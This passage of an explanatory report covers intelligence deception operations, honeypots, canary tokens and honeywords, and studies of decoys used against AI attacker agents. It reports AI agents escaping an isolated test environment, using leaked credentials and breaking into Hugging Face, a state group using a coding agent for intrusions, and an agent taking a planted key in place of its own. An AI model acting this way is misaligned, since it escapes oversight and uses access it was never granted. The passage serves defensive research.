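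The operation had three aims before it was used to mislead Soviet chemists, according to Kirkus's review of Wise's book: to expose the spies who dealt with Cassidy, to learn how they worked, and to keep them too busy to recruit real traitors. The spies' questions to Cassidy also revealed gaps in Soviet knowledge that American officials could exploit, much as Vetrov's shopping list later did.

#### The nerve agent that would not keep

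A technical deception became possible when the Army posted Cassidy to Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where its scientists developed nerve agents. He worked there from 1962 to 1969 and handled the files, so he had a believable reason to see the formulas. Edgewood's chemists had made an agent related to sarin that was extremely poisonous but too unstable to store in a weapon. The Joint Chiefs agreed to let Cassidy pass its formula to the GRU under the name GJ. They hoped that Soviet laboratories would waste years and money on a weapon the Americans had already abandoned.

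GJ was clever bait because a Soviet chemist who made a small quantity would have found it as deadly as the documents claimed. The most obvious test would therefore have supported the deception, which concerned GJ's prospects as a weapon. But the plan depended on Soviet chemists failing where American chemists had failed, and the Americans couldn't be sure they would. Even unsuccessful work on GJ might have taught the Soviets something useful about related compounds.

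Soviet scientists later developed a family of nerve agents called Novichok. Wise interviewed Vil Mirzayanov, a Soviet chemist who had revealed its existence, and described it as ten times more powerful than anything in the American arsenal. Penguin Random House says that the deception "could have spurred" Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. The cautious wording is appropriate because the Soviet Union already had a large nerve-agent programme, and a later discovery in the same field does not show that GJ caused it. Laboratory records tracing the work from GJ to Novichok would settle the matter, but none are public. The lack of records also weakens any claim that GJ succeeded, since nobody has shown how much time or money Soviet chemists spent on it.

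The American files might at least show what the planners believed. When Wise asked for them, the Army said it had no record of the case, then admitted it had found a file but refused to release it. His account therefore rests largely on some 450 interviews with about 200 people.

#### What continued contact proves

Shocker had clearer results as counter-espionage. Wise says the FBI identified all ten people Moscow sent for the case. After Cassidy's years at Edgewood, the Army transferred him to Florida, where Soviet embassy officers could not follow him because they had to stay within 25 miles of Washington. The GRU had to use a Mexican student with no link to the embassy, and in March 1971 FBI agents filmed the student collecting a hollow rock from the foot of a palm tree. Two agents following the man's family through Minnesota died in 1977 when their small plane crashed in a storm. The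 FBI confronted the man the next year, and by Wise's account the Soviets then had strong grounds to suspect Cassidy.

Until then, the main evidence that the GRU trusted Cassidy was that it kept meeting him, paying him and asking him questions. The Daily Beast's *From Russia's Secret Espionage Archives* describes a 1971 KGB manual that told officers not to break off suddenly with a contact they had exposed as a plant, but to meet him less and less often and then stop. A deceiver could mistake this gradual withdrawal for a lull, so continued meetings are not proof of trust. The GRU was a separate service and may have worked differently, but its decision to risk an undercover agent on Cassidy in 1971 suggests that it still trusted him then. That decision does not show whether Soviet chemists believed his documents about GJ.

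### The false story about American germ weapons

American officials ran a related deception about biological weapons, with much looser supervision. President Nixon announced the end of the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, written testimony for the US Congress, Leitenberg (2014) says the FBI and the Army had been misleading Soviet intelligence about chemical and biological research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the programme was secretly continuing. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, linked the false reports to Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer secretly working for the Americans.

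According to Leitenberg, other American agencies knew nothing about this. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in April 1972 and violated it from the day it took effect in 1975.

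The order of events makes it reasonable to ask whether the lie encouraged the expansion. Ramsay, in *Cold War Stories*, quotes a newsletter's report of a talk in which Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, said that an American deception might have spurred the Soviets to make deadlier agents. The newsletter itself presents the backfire as fact. It also attributes the false story about biological weapons to Cassidy's operation, so it is a poor guide to which deception might have had which effect.

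Leitenberg has made two different judgements, and writers often quote only one. In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, he and Raymond Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake". Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as saying that it "may have led to" a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. In his 2014 testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the false reports did not affect the decision to violate the treaty on a massive scale. The two judgements are compatible, since the Soviet leadership could have decided to cheat for its own reasons and then made more anthrax because it thought the Americans were making it too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book, suggests that the campaign may have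 reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held.

The documents do not show which of these possibilities is correct. Leitenberg notes that the papers he obtained from the Communist Party's Central Committee never mention the American deception. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least 14 years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence about what the leadership believed in 1971. His interviews are better evidence, although the people he spoke to were recalling a very secret decision long afterwards, and some had helped to run the programme. The claim that American lies caused the Soviet expansion is disputed, and Leitenberg's evidence weighs against its strongest version.

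The effect of genuine American information is easier to see than a false rumour's influence on a committee, because researchers can compare Soviet weapons with American ones. Leitenberg says the Defense Department carelessly published technical details of its biological bomblets, which the Soviets apparently obtained and copied. FAS reports that one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design.

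### Operation Merlin

During the Clinton administration, the CIA tried to slow Iran's nuclear work by passing it a flawed design for a firing set, the electrical component that sets off the explosives in a nuclear bomb. American specialists altered drawings of a Russian firing set, and the CIA gave the drawings to a Russian nuclear engineer who had moved to the United States. He posed as a scientist in need of money and, in early 2000, left them at the Vienna office of Iran's mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites.

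James Risen, a New York Times reporter, revealed the operation in his 2006 book *State of War*. He wrote that the engineer noticed a flaw soon after the CIA showed him the drawings, and enclosed a letter telling the Iranians that the design had problems and offering to help. If so, the CIA may have helped the programme it meant to delay, because Iranian scientists could have set the faulty parts aside and learned from the rest. Risen thought they might also have checked the drawings against designs from other suppliers.

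The CIA gave its side in January 2015 at the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former officer who had managed the engineer. Prosecutors accused Sterling of disclosing the operation to Risen, which he denied. CIA witnesses said the operation was carefully planned and rejected Risen's description of it as reckless. They said the engineer had noticed that the drawings were incomplete but had not discovered the deliberate flaws. They also described a test in which American specialists, who did not know where the flaws were, needed months to build a working component from the drawings.

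That test supports the CIA's claim that the flaws were hard to find. It also suggests that a capable team could eventually get past enough of them to learn something, which was Risen's worry. Iran's engineers may have been less experienced than the American testers, but they had no deadline and could have looked for outside help. The jury convicted Sterling of disclosing secrets, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. The verdict did not settle whether the operation had worked, and the CIA's witnesses were not independent, since some of them had run it.

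The CIA had very few ways of finding out. Risen reports that American intelligence noticed that an Iranian official in Vienna changed his travel plans and flew home soon after the delivery. At most, this suggests that somebody collected the package. Iran is not known to have taken up the engineer's offer of help. Officials may have recognised a trap, ignored an unsolicited parcel, or used the drawings without needing him. No public evidence shows that Merlin delayed or advanced an Iranian weapon.

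The trial also made inspectors' work harder. CIA papers released in court showed that an intelligence service had planted weapon designs on a country the IAEA was investigating for weapons work. An inspector who finds a suspicious drawing in such a country has to consider whether a foreign service put it there.

### The Macron campaign's false documents

In 2017 Emmanuel Macron's French presidential campaign tried something much closer to what a company could do. Hackers were sending its staff phishing emails that led to fake login pages designed to collect passwords. Mounir Mahjoubi, the campaign's digital director, said his team responded by flooding those pages with logins, some real and some false. He told the New York Times after the election that it had also created false accounts and filled them with false documents.

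Mahjoubi said that the method had slowed the attackers by forcing them to check what was real, but that he did not think it had stopped them. "Even if it made them lose one minute, we're happy," he told the newspaper. He would not describe the false documents or say whether any of them had appeared in the leak.

Two days before the final vote, somebody published more than 20,000 emails connected with the campaign, which quickly announced that the attackers had mixed fakes with genuine messages. WikiLeaks later said it had verified more than 21,000 emails by checking the digital signatures that mail servers attach to many messages. But such a signature proves only that a message passed through a particular server unaltered. A false email that the campaign's staff wrote and sent from a campaign account would also have passed this test.

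Nobody has measured the effect of the Macron campaign's deception. Nobody outside the campaign has published a list of the planted files, and the hackers have not said how long they spent sorting them. American prosecutors charged GRU officers with the hacking in 2020, and the French government publicly blamed the GRU in 2025, but it is still not known whether the false material cost the hackers any time. Macron's victory is not evidence that the deception worked, because he was well ahead in the polls, the leak came just before the legal ban on campaigning took effect, and French news organisations largely followed official advice not to publish the contents.

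The decoys may also have helped the campaign because, once it said that false documents were circulating, readers had a reason to distrust damaging ones. A political campaign can benefit from such doubt, but a developer trying to mislead a rival's researchers needs them to believe the false material.

### Conditions that recur

The operations that kept an adversary's trust for years put their bait where the adversary was already looking. The Abwehr questioned agents it had sent itself, and the GRU thought it had found Cassidy. Merlin's package came unrequested from a stranger, and intelligence officers learn to distrust such deliveries. A network intruder is more like the GRU, because it searches for documents and chooses which to take. A planted file in a folder it has already visited could seem like its own discovery.

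Deceivers also had to give away valuable secrets, as two cases in the KGB manual show. In one, a West German journalist whom the KGB suspected of being a plant correctly identified a man in Paris as an intelligence officer. The KGB believed the man was West Germany's station chief there. The Daily Beast points out that West Germany may have thought the deception was worth exposing him, or may have known that his cover was already gone. Giving away a secret the enemy already has does the least harm, provided the deceiver is right about what the enemy knows. In the other case, a clerk in the Spanish foreign ministry who was working for the CIA sold Spain's diplomatic code to the Cubans. The CIA may have found this loss easier to accept because it fell on an ally. A developer could similarly be tempted to give away secrets that belong to its customers or partners.

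Supervision mattered because the people running an operation tend to see only their own part of it. The departments on the Twenty Committee could object to a release that would hurt them or contradict another agent's report. But when the FBI and the Army falsely told the Soviets that America was secretly keeping up its germ weapons programme after the White House had ended it, the National Security Council did not find out until early 1971. This lie was more dangerous than a useless formula that might waste an opponent's time, because a false report that a rival is cheating gives the opponent a reason to cheat as well.

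Adversaries ran their own checks, some of them very thorough. The KGB manual describes a German prisoner, called Guber, whom the Soviets trained for years to spy in West Germany. When they checked his story, a neighbour said that his supposed father had no children. The British had removed the archive of the university where Guber claimed to have studied, so Soviet agents found a former accountant there who had kept private lists of wartime ration cards. Guber was on none of them, and the KGB concluded that the British had planted him. In the Spanish case, the KGB gave the clerk a suitcase with a hidden microphone, which revealed whom he was working for. The manual describes plants that the KGB caught, so it can't show how many the KGB missed.

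Suspicion can also lead a spy service to reject genuine material. In 1973 the KGB's chief in Mexico City turned away Philip Agee, a former CIA officer with real secrets, because his offer looked too good to be true. Agee took them to the Cubans instead. If a deception makes a thief reject good material, the defender benefits even when the thief believes none of the lies. Reed said something similar about Soviet engineers after Farewell, but he did not estimate how much sound technology they rejected.

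A spy's employers can also make the deceiver's work easier. After Aldrich Ames began betraying the CIA's Soviet agents in 1985, the KGB replaced some with its own people and forced others to cooperate, then used them to send the CIA a mix of true and false information. Some CIA officers knew or suspected that the KGB controlled these sources but passed on their reports anyway, and some of the reports reached Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush. Intelligence officers whose standing depends on a source may defend it long after the evidence suggests they shouldn't. But a deceiver can't count on the scientists who receive the material to overlook its flaws, since they have to make it work.

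Only Britain had regular, independent evidence of what its adversary believed. The FBI got a partial view from Cassidy's handlers, while the CIA in Vienna and Macron's staff had almost no such evidence. An AI developer could record which planted files an intruder opened and copied, but, much like the CIA after the Vienna delivery, it would have little evidence of whether researchers in a foreign laboratory believed them. To find out, it would need a source inside that laboratory or help from an intelligence service that had one.

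These published cases are also a biased sample. People running a deception that still works have every reason to keep quiet, and a victim who never notices cannot report it. Embarrassing failures also stay secret, as Wise found when the Army denied having a file on Shocker. The known cases became public in unusual ways. Masterman published his account in 1972, long after Germany's defeat, journalists exposed Shocker and Merlin, and Macron's staff described their own work after he won. Nobody knows how many operations remain hidden or what share of them succeeded, so a success rate calculated from the known cases would mean very little.

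## How do honeypots and canary data work, and how often do they succeed?

In August 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, looked into a 75-cent error in the laboratory's accounts for computer time. He found that an intruder had gained administrator privileges and was using the laboratory's machines to reach military computers. Stoll let the intruder continue for most of a year to trace him. He described the investigation in a 1988 article, *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, and a book, *The Cuckoo's Egg*.

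Stoll attached printers to the incoming lines to copy the intruder's keystrokes without leaving any sign on the computers he could inspect. The intruder tried about 450 computers and got into more than 30. He searched their files for words such as "nuclear" and "SDI", the initials of Reagan's missile-defence project. Engineers traced his calls as far as West Germany, but he usually hung up before they could finish tracing them through the local telephone exchanges.

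In January 1987 Stoll gave the intruder a reason to stay connected. He filled an account with long, dull, official-looking files about SDINET, an invented computer network for the missile-defence project. He set the permissions so that only the account's owner or an administrator could read them. This kept out honest users but not the intruder, who had stolen administrator's powers. The intruder found the files and spent more than an hour on them, and the engineers traced him to Hannover. One file included an invitation to write in for further documents, and about three months later a man in Pittsburgh wrote to the laboratory asking for some of them. Only someone who had seen the planted file could have known what to ask for, so the letter was strong evidence that the intruder was passing on what he stole.

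In 1990 a German court convicted Markus Hess, the intruder, and two accomplices of spying for the KGB. The trial supports the main points of Stoll's story, which otherwise rests on his own account. The fake SDINET files succeeded because they wasted an hour of Hess's time and exposed someone in Pittsburgh who had read them. Stoll didn't need any Soviet engineer to believe in the network, and there is no evidence that the files misled Soviet work on missile defence.

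### What sets off the alarm

Modern decoys automate what Stoll did by hand. The invented AI developer's honeypot might be a server named as if it held an unreleased model, and any connection to it would trigger an alarm.

The value of that alarm depends on where the honeypot sits. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on AI services, describes an earlier honeypot that imitated five such services on the open internet. It received 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days, or more than 800 a day. A defender can learn from those requests what attackers are trying, but couldn't investigate each one. A similar server deep inside a company's network might go untouched for months, so a single connection would deserve attention.

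A honeypot also has to respond to whoever connects. If it returns only a few fixed replies, it is cheap and safe to run, but a skilled intruder soon recognises it. A full working system is more convincing, but an intruder who takes control of it can use it to attack other machines. *SoK* (Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, describes this conflict between realism and safety as a long-standing problem that language models were supposed to solve.

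Canary data applies the same idea to a file or a password. The simplest decoy file sits on a monitored server, which raises an alarm when someone opens or copies the file. Some decoy files also link to a tiny image on the defender's server. If the thief opens the file on a computer that is online, the word processor fetches the image, which reveals the thief's internet address.

A thief can read a planted false password or access key without triggering an alarm, which goes off only when someone tries to log in with it. A defender can therefore detect a theft it didn't see, because the thief has to try the key on a system the defender controls to find out whether it works. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) recommends planting a different key on every machine, so that the alarm also identifies which machine the key was stolen from. Cox co-founded Tracebit,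 which sells canaries.

Honeywords are false passwords stored alongside real ones to help detect theft of the list. Computers normally keep passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who copies the list can guess passwords, scramble each guess and look for matches. In the scheme the cryptographers Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed in 2013, the list might contain 20 scrambled passwords for each user, of which 19 are false. A separate, better-protected computer records only which of the 20 is real. A thief who recovers all 20 and chooses one at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking a false one. Users almost never type a false password from the list by accident, so an attempt to log in with one suggests that somebody has stolen and cracked the list.

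| Decoy | Event that raises the alarm | How a thief can avoid raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Someone connects to it | Work only on machines that staff visibly use |
| Decoy file on a monitored server | Someone opens or copies it | Take a copy from an unmonitored backup |
| Decoy file with a hidden link | Someone opens it on a computer that is online | Open it on an isolated computer |
| Planted credential | Someone tries to log in with it | Read it and never use it |
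| Honeyword | Someone logs in with a false password from the stolen list | Choose the real password, or get in another way |

This kind of bait now takes little labour to write. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) tested 210 prompts for making language models produce seven kinds of bait, including configuration files, log files, invoices and honeywords. It reported promising results with models that are now several generations old. These items only have to look worth opening or trying, whereas a false research result has to convince an expert who reads it.

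### How far to trust an alarm

The usual argument for decoys is that honest users never touch them, so an alarm almost certainly means an intruder. That probability depends on how rare intrusions are and how often something harmless sets off the decoy.

If an intruder is active on 0.1 per cent of days, that is about ten days in 10,000. Decoys that detect the intruder on 30 per cent of those days will raise about three real alarms. If false alarms occur on 0.01 per cent of days, there will be about one in the same period, so three of the four alarms, or about 75 per cent, will be real. If false alarms occur on 1 per cent of days, there will be about 100, and only three of the 103 alarms, or about 3 per cent, will be real.

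The general formula, with *p* for the daily chance of an intrusion, *d* for the chance of detecting it and *f* for the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, is

chance that an alarm is real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Better detection does little for a decoy that gives too many false alarms. If the decoys caught 90 per cent of intrusions but still gave a false alarm on 1 per cent of days, only about 8 per cent of alarms would be real. The defender gains much more by moving the decoy to a place where backup programs, virus scanners and curious employees won't touch it. A lack of alarms isn't very reassuring either, since at the original detection rate the decoys miss seven intrusion days in ten.

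AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, are a new source of false alarms. In *Optional Traps*, an independent study of decoys, Ghifiardi (2026) gave an agent a legitimate job and the correct access key. The agent found a planted key that appeared to have leaked, used it instead of its own, and lost its access when the defence reacted. This happened in a single trial with a small model, so it doesn't establish a rate. But an AI developer probably has more agents on its network than most companies, and even a few such mistakes a year would move it towards the 3 per cent case. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as a strong signal but not proof, and responding in ways that are easy to reverse.

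### Tracing a leak through different copies

A canary trap helps investigators trace a stolen document after it turns up outside the network. The defender gives each recipient a slightly different version. If an internal paper has ten places where the author can independently choose between two harmless wordings, such as "large" and "big", there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible versions, enough for a developer to give each of 200 researchers a unique one. If a complete copy appears on a rival's website, investigators can use those ten choices to identify the researcher who received it. That researcher may have done nothing wrong if a network intruder stole the copy, but investigators still learn which account to examine.

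The trap becomes less precise if only part of the text leaks. If the leaked part includes only seven of the ten places, eight possible versions match it. If the developer assigned its 200 versions at random, one or two researchers besides the leaker will probably have versions that match too.

A thief with two copies can do more damage by comparing them. Two random versions differ in five of the ten places on average, and a simple program can list the differences. The thief can then rewrite those passages, or mix the two versions so that the result points to an innocent person. Places where all the thief's copies have the same wording stay hidden and still help trace the leak, since five of them narrow the 1,024 versions to 32. With *c* copies, the expected number of hidden places is 10 × 2^(1−*c*), which gives five for two copies, 2.5 for three and 1.25 for four, a number of copies that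 an intruder with several stolen accounts could easily collect.

The thief might not even need a second copy, because asking a language model to paraphrase the paper would remove most differences in wording. Differences in substance last longer, since a paraphrase of a training method normally keeps its numbers. In their 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list altered training recipes (the steps and settings a developer uses to train a model) as canaries at the fourth of their five security levels. In their benchmark, the alterations are meant to trace a leak, not to mislead a rival.

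Tracing a leak and misleading a thief call for different alterations. A change made for tracing should not affect how well the recipe works, because the developer's own staff will be using it. A recipe meant to mislead has to do harm, so the developer must keep it away from its own staff. Tracing works only if the developer sees the leaked copy. That may happen if an employee posts the recipe online or takes it to a new job, but a foreign laboratory that uses a stolen recipe in secret has no reason to publish it.

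The central principle of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scheme is compartmentalisation, which means limiting each secret to the people who need it. This would also make a canary trap easier to run, since an investigator with 12 possible sources needs fewer differences between copies than one with 1,200. But they warn that the scheme's fourth and fifth levels would probably change how a research organisation works and might require help from government.

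### Decoys against professional attackers

The Tularosa Study, which Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and other American researchers designed, is the best-known experiment on how decoys affect skilled people. More than 130 professional red-teamers, whom organisations hire to find weaknesses in their networks by attacking them, spent two days trying to break into a test network.

Some participants faced a network with decoy machines, and others faced one without. In each case, the researchers told some participants that deception might be in use and told the rest nothing about it. A warning could change people's behaviour even when there were no decoys. Including a group that was warned but faced no decoys let the researchers separate the effect of the decoys from the effect of worrying about them.

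Ferguson-Walter and colleagues reported the main results in 2021, in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. They compared how far the participants in each group got, and found that decoys combined with a warning had the greatest effect on the attackers' behaviour, compared with the group that had neither. A warning gives attackers a chance to look for the traps, but it also makes them doubt the real machines, and checking takes time.

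The result is good evidence that decoys can hinder skilled people during a short attack, but each of the four groups had only about 33 of the 130 participants, too few to measure small differences well. The participants also had less to lose than real spies, who may face arrest or ruin an operation if they touch the wrong machine. That risk could make real spies more careful and so slower, but they also have far more than two days.

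The decoys hindered the red-teamers most when the researchers had told them to expect deception. This result offers little support for feeding a rival false research, which depends on the thief suspecting nothing.

### Decoys against AI attackers

Spies now get much of their help from machines, so whether a decoy fools an AI agent matters for espionage too. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, and the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Most of the large tests of decoys against AI agents published in 2026 come from companies that sell security products.

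#### Naming the trap and entering it

Horizon3.ai, which sells automated security testing, summarised its own study in a white paper, *Hacking the Hackers*. Its researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton showed 21 AI models 174 snapshots of what an attacker sees while exploring a system, such as file listings and web traffic. Some lines contained real weaknesses and some contained traps. The models marked the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps, which produced 10,962 decisions.

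The models attacked planted bait 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people. Horizon3.ai took the human figure from an earlier study of 47 participants rather than its own tests. Even the most cautious model attacked 61 per cent of the time. When a model wrote in its reasoning that something looked like a trap, it still attacked 73 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98 per cent of its reasoning and attacked 73 per cent of them, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick recognised 10 per cent and attacked 68 per cent. Across the 21 models, the company found almost no correlation between recognising traps and avoiding them, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate correlation.

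The models also found far more of the real weaknesses than people did, 77.6 per cent against 44 per cent. So they marked real weaknesses and bait at almost the same rate. They may have been readier than people to mark anything that looked promising, which would make sense in a test where marking a trap had no consequences. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026), the security blogger hrbrmstr points out that each model answered in a single step, with no tools and no memory of earlier answers. An agent in a real network sees what happens after each action and can change its approach.

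In the human study, deception had reduced attacks on real weaknesses by 22 per cent, because people spent some of their attention on the bait. Horizon3.ai found no reliable reduction with the models, which tended to mark both the bait and the real weaknesses. It recommends using decoys to detect AI attackers but not relying on decoys to divert them.

#### Agents in a working network

In an earlier benchmark, Tracebit tested ten leading models as attacking agents in a live environment on Amazon's cloud service. Tracebit says that its canaries gave a warning before the attack succeeded in 95.9 per cent of the runs that ended in a compromise. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the canaries gave defenders about eight minutes' notice. That may be enough time for an automatic system to lock an account, but hardly enough for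 a person to wake up and read the alert. The 95.9 per cent figure covers only attacks, so it doesn't measure how often employees or their own agents would set off the same canaries.

Tracebit followed this with *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), a report on 773 runs with seven models. Each agent began with limited permissions and had two hours to reach protected data, run its own code or gain greater powers. All the environments contained ordinary canaries. Some also contained one or all of nine "context bombs", Tracebit's name for planted material meant to influence what an AI attacker does next. Each model completed about ten runs in each set-up.

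With ordinary canaries alone, agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. This was expected, because a canary only raises an alarm and nobody in the test responded. With all nine context bombs, agents succeeded in 13 of 70 runs. One technique was a fake security report that described the real targets as canaries. Four of the models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in two of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and stopped without exploiting the real weaknesses.

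The techniques slowed agents more easily than they stopped them. When one technique gave agents encrypted material to crack, GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first objective instead of four, but it still succeeded in all ten runs. OpenAI's Astra spent 81 minutes on a network with all nine techniques, compared with nine minutes without them, and reached an objective in eight of ten runs. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its methods to end up in the training data of future models.

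The company's cost figures would mean little to a state. For the six models with complete records, AI spending per objective reached rose 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10, mostly because the agents reached fewer objectives, not because they spent more on each run. Tracebit itself notes that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can make many attempts at once.

Tracebit excluded runs in which a model refused the task, a provider blocked it or something broke. This is reasonable for studying deception alone, but it makes the figures hard to apply to attackers in general. Tracebit also has a commercial interest in the results. In *Deception vs autonomous AI attackers*, it calls offensive AI agents "an existential threat" to a company like itself, because customers had begun to ask whether its canaries still worked.

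#### An independent test

Ghifiardi's experiment separates catching an attacker from stopping one, two results that the companies' headline figures tend to combine, though it did not repeat either company's test. Ghifiardi built a mock records service with a deliberate flaw, a web page for programmers that leaked the real access key. A small AI model then attacked the service 60 times, 20 in each of three set-ups.

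With the leak in place, the model stole the records in all 20 runs. After Ghifiardi closed the page, it failed in all 20. In the third set-up, the page was back but returned a planted key, and the model again failed every time. The decoy therefore prevented theft no better than closing the page did. But it let the system identify the attacker and cut off its access in 19 of the 20 runs, which a closed page could not do.

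The bait's placement seems to have mattered a great deal. In a preliminary trial, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and put decoys elsewhere on the service. A somewhat larger model found the real key, stole the records in six requests and never looked at a decoy. He tried this only once with each of two kinds of decoy, and his models were far smaller than the leading ones. Even 20 failures out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of up to 16 per cent. Still, like SDINET and the GRU's supposed discovery of Cassidy, the trial suggests that bait works best where the adversary is already looking.

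#### Does a warning help?

Test results conflict on how knowing about decoys affects AI attackers. In Horizon3.ai's study, models that suspected a trap usually attacked it anyway. But Tracebit says that simply warning a model about possible deception can greatly reduce the share of runs that end in full compromise, much as a warning hindered the red-teamers in the Tularosa Study. According to hrbrmstr, the Horizon3.ai researchers acknowledged this conflict and called for further work. In *Rouxii* (2026), however, AI attackers did far better against widely used honeypots when their instructions prepared them for deception.

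These findings may be compatible. A model that marks lines in a snapshot loses nothing by marking a trap, whereas an agent told that any key might expose it could leave real keys alone. Instructions for dealing with a honeypot might have the opposite effect, because they give the agent something more useful to do than hold back. This is a guess, because nobody has run all three versions on the same models in the same network. A state service would presumably choose whichever instructions worked best for it.

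#### OpenAI's experience

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two OpenAI employees, Michael Dalton and Eric Wallace, described the incident at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, according to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026). Cox quotes them as saying that "honey tokens and deception can introduce uncertainty into the agents' behavior", since an agent cannot be sure whether a key it has found will expose it. CounterCraft's *Deception Made OpenAI's List of Countermeasures* (2026) quotes nearly the same words. Both companies sell deception products, so they had reason to publicise the remark.

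OpenAI's written record is more modest. Its technical report on the incident lists measures for detecting suspicious activity, including "deception-based tripwires" that the company is adding to its research systems, but gives no details or results. The report still documents a leading AI developer adopting deception inside its own network, although the intruders OpenAI had in mind were its own agents.

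Judging from the report's timeline, planted keys would have had a good chance of catching those agents. On 9 July they found another organisation's leaked credentials in a public archive and used them within 45 minutes. The next day they found 14 working Hugging Face keys in a public dataset and shared them with one another. A false key would probably have raised an alarm as soon as an agent tried it. Instead, the failure of an internal software store in early July alerted OpenAI's staff, more than two months after agents had first written a file to it. But the agents were in a hurry to solve test problems and had little reason to fear discovery, whereas a spy who wants to stay for years would be more careful with a key that was so easy to find.

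### What the tests leave out

The longest of these experiments lasted two days, but a developer that wanted to mislead a state intelligence service would have to keep up the deception for months.

The experiments also measured only what attackers did inside the network, but a state service can do much of its checking after it has taken the files, without setting off an alarm. Its analysts can compare a new training method with hundreds of documents they stole earlier and ask a language model to look for contradictions. Its engineers can try the method on a small model before using it on a large one. None of the experiments tested anything like the KGB's search for Guber's name in an accountant's old ration lists.

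A closer test would give a team of AI researchers an archive of real and false results, several weeks, and enough computing power to check whatever they liked. The experimenters would measure how many false results the team accepted, how much work it wasted on them, and how much it learned from the real ones. The CIA's test of the Merlin drawings came closer to this than any of the experiments on decoys.

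## Could false research mislead a rival AI developer?

A rival AI developer can check stolen research by running the experiments itself. Its chance of spotting a lie depends on how much checking costs, and in AI research much of that cost is computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use it. The same resources let a rival test the recipe, so the laboratories that would gain most from a theft are also the hardest to fool.

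### What a rival can test cheaply

Stolen code is usually the easiest material to check, because engineers can run it and see whether it works. To test a training recipe or a data mixture (the proportions of web pages, books, code and other material in the training data), they have to do a training run. A plan contains nothing to run, so a rival can only wait and see whether the developer carries it out.

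| Stolen material | Cheap check | Falsehood that costs more to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Run it and compare the output with a trusted version | A fault that appears only when thousands of chips work together |
| Training recipe | Train a small model with it | A claim that it helps only in very large models |
| Experimental result | Repeat the experiment on a small model | A report that a good method failed |
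| Data mixture | Train two small models on different mixtures | A claim about a skill that only large models acquire |
| Plan | Compare it with the developer's hiring and purchases | A false reason for a real decision |

A false technique is less likely to mislead a rival for long if it is cheap to test. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe methods for improving a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning and prompting, as relatively cheap and straightforward to apply, so a rival could expose a false one in days. False claims about the main training run would take longer to expose because that stage is the most expensive.

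The computing needed for that run is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. If a developer reduces both in proportion, a model a tenth of the full size needs about 1 per cent as much computing. A model a hundredth of the full size needs about 0.01 per cent as much, so a rival could train 100 of them with about 1 per cent of the computing needed for a full run.

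Suppose a planted write-up claims that a new way of adjusting the size of each training step saves 20 per cent of the computing, even in small models. The rival trains one small model with the change and one without, sees no saving, and may start to distrust everything else from the same folder. If the write-up claims that the saving appears only in the largest models, the small test will show no saving whether the claim is true or false. The rival can try several sizes and look for a trend, but no test below the size at which the benefit supposedly begins could disprove the claim. A careful researcher would still ask why the benefit begins there, so the write-up would need a convincing explanation.

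A false report that a good method failed is also hard to expose. The rival saves money by believing it, so it has little reason to check. Even if it tries the method, only a success would reveal the lie, because a failure could mean that its engineers set the method up badly. A rival that believes the report loses a useful method without seeing anything go wrong. But the report does no harm if the rival would never have tried the method, and another laboratory may publish a success with it. These arguments are based on cost rather than on trials with working AI researchers.

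### False patents from WE-FORGE

WE-FORGE, a program from Dartmouth College, automatically writes believable fake technical documents and hides a real one among them, so a thief has to work out which to trust. *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft* (Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains how the program chooses what to change.

The program first reads a large collection of documents from the same field, such as 10,000 computer science patents. It learns a list of numbers for each word, called a word embedding, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. It then discards everything except nouns, which carry much of the technical content, and sorts them into 1,000 clusters. The program can replace any noun with another from its cluster. In a chemistry patent, for example, it might replace one solvent with another.

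Next, the program scores how important each noun is to the document it is protecting:

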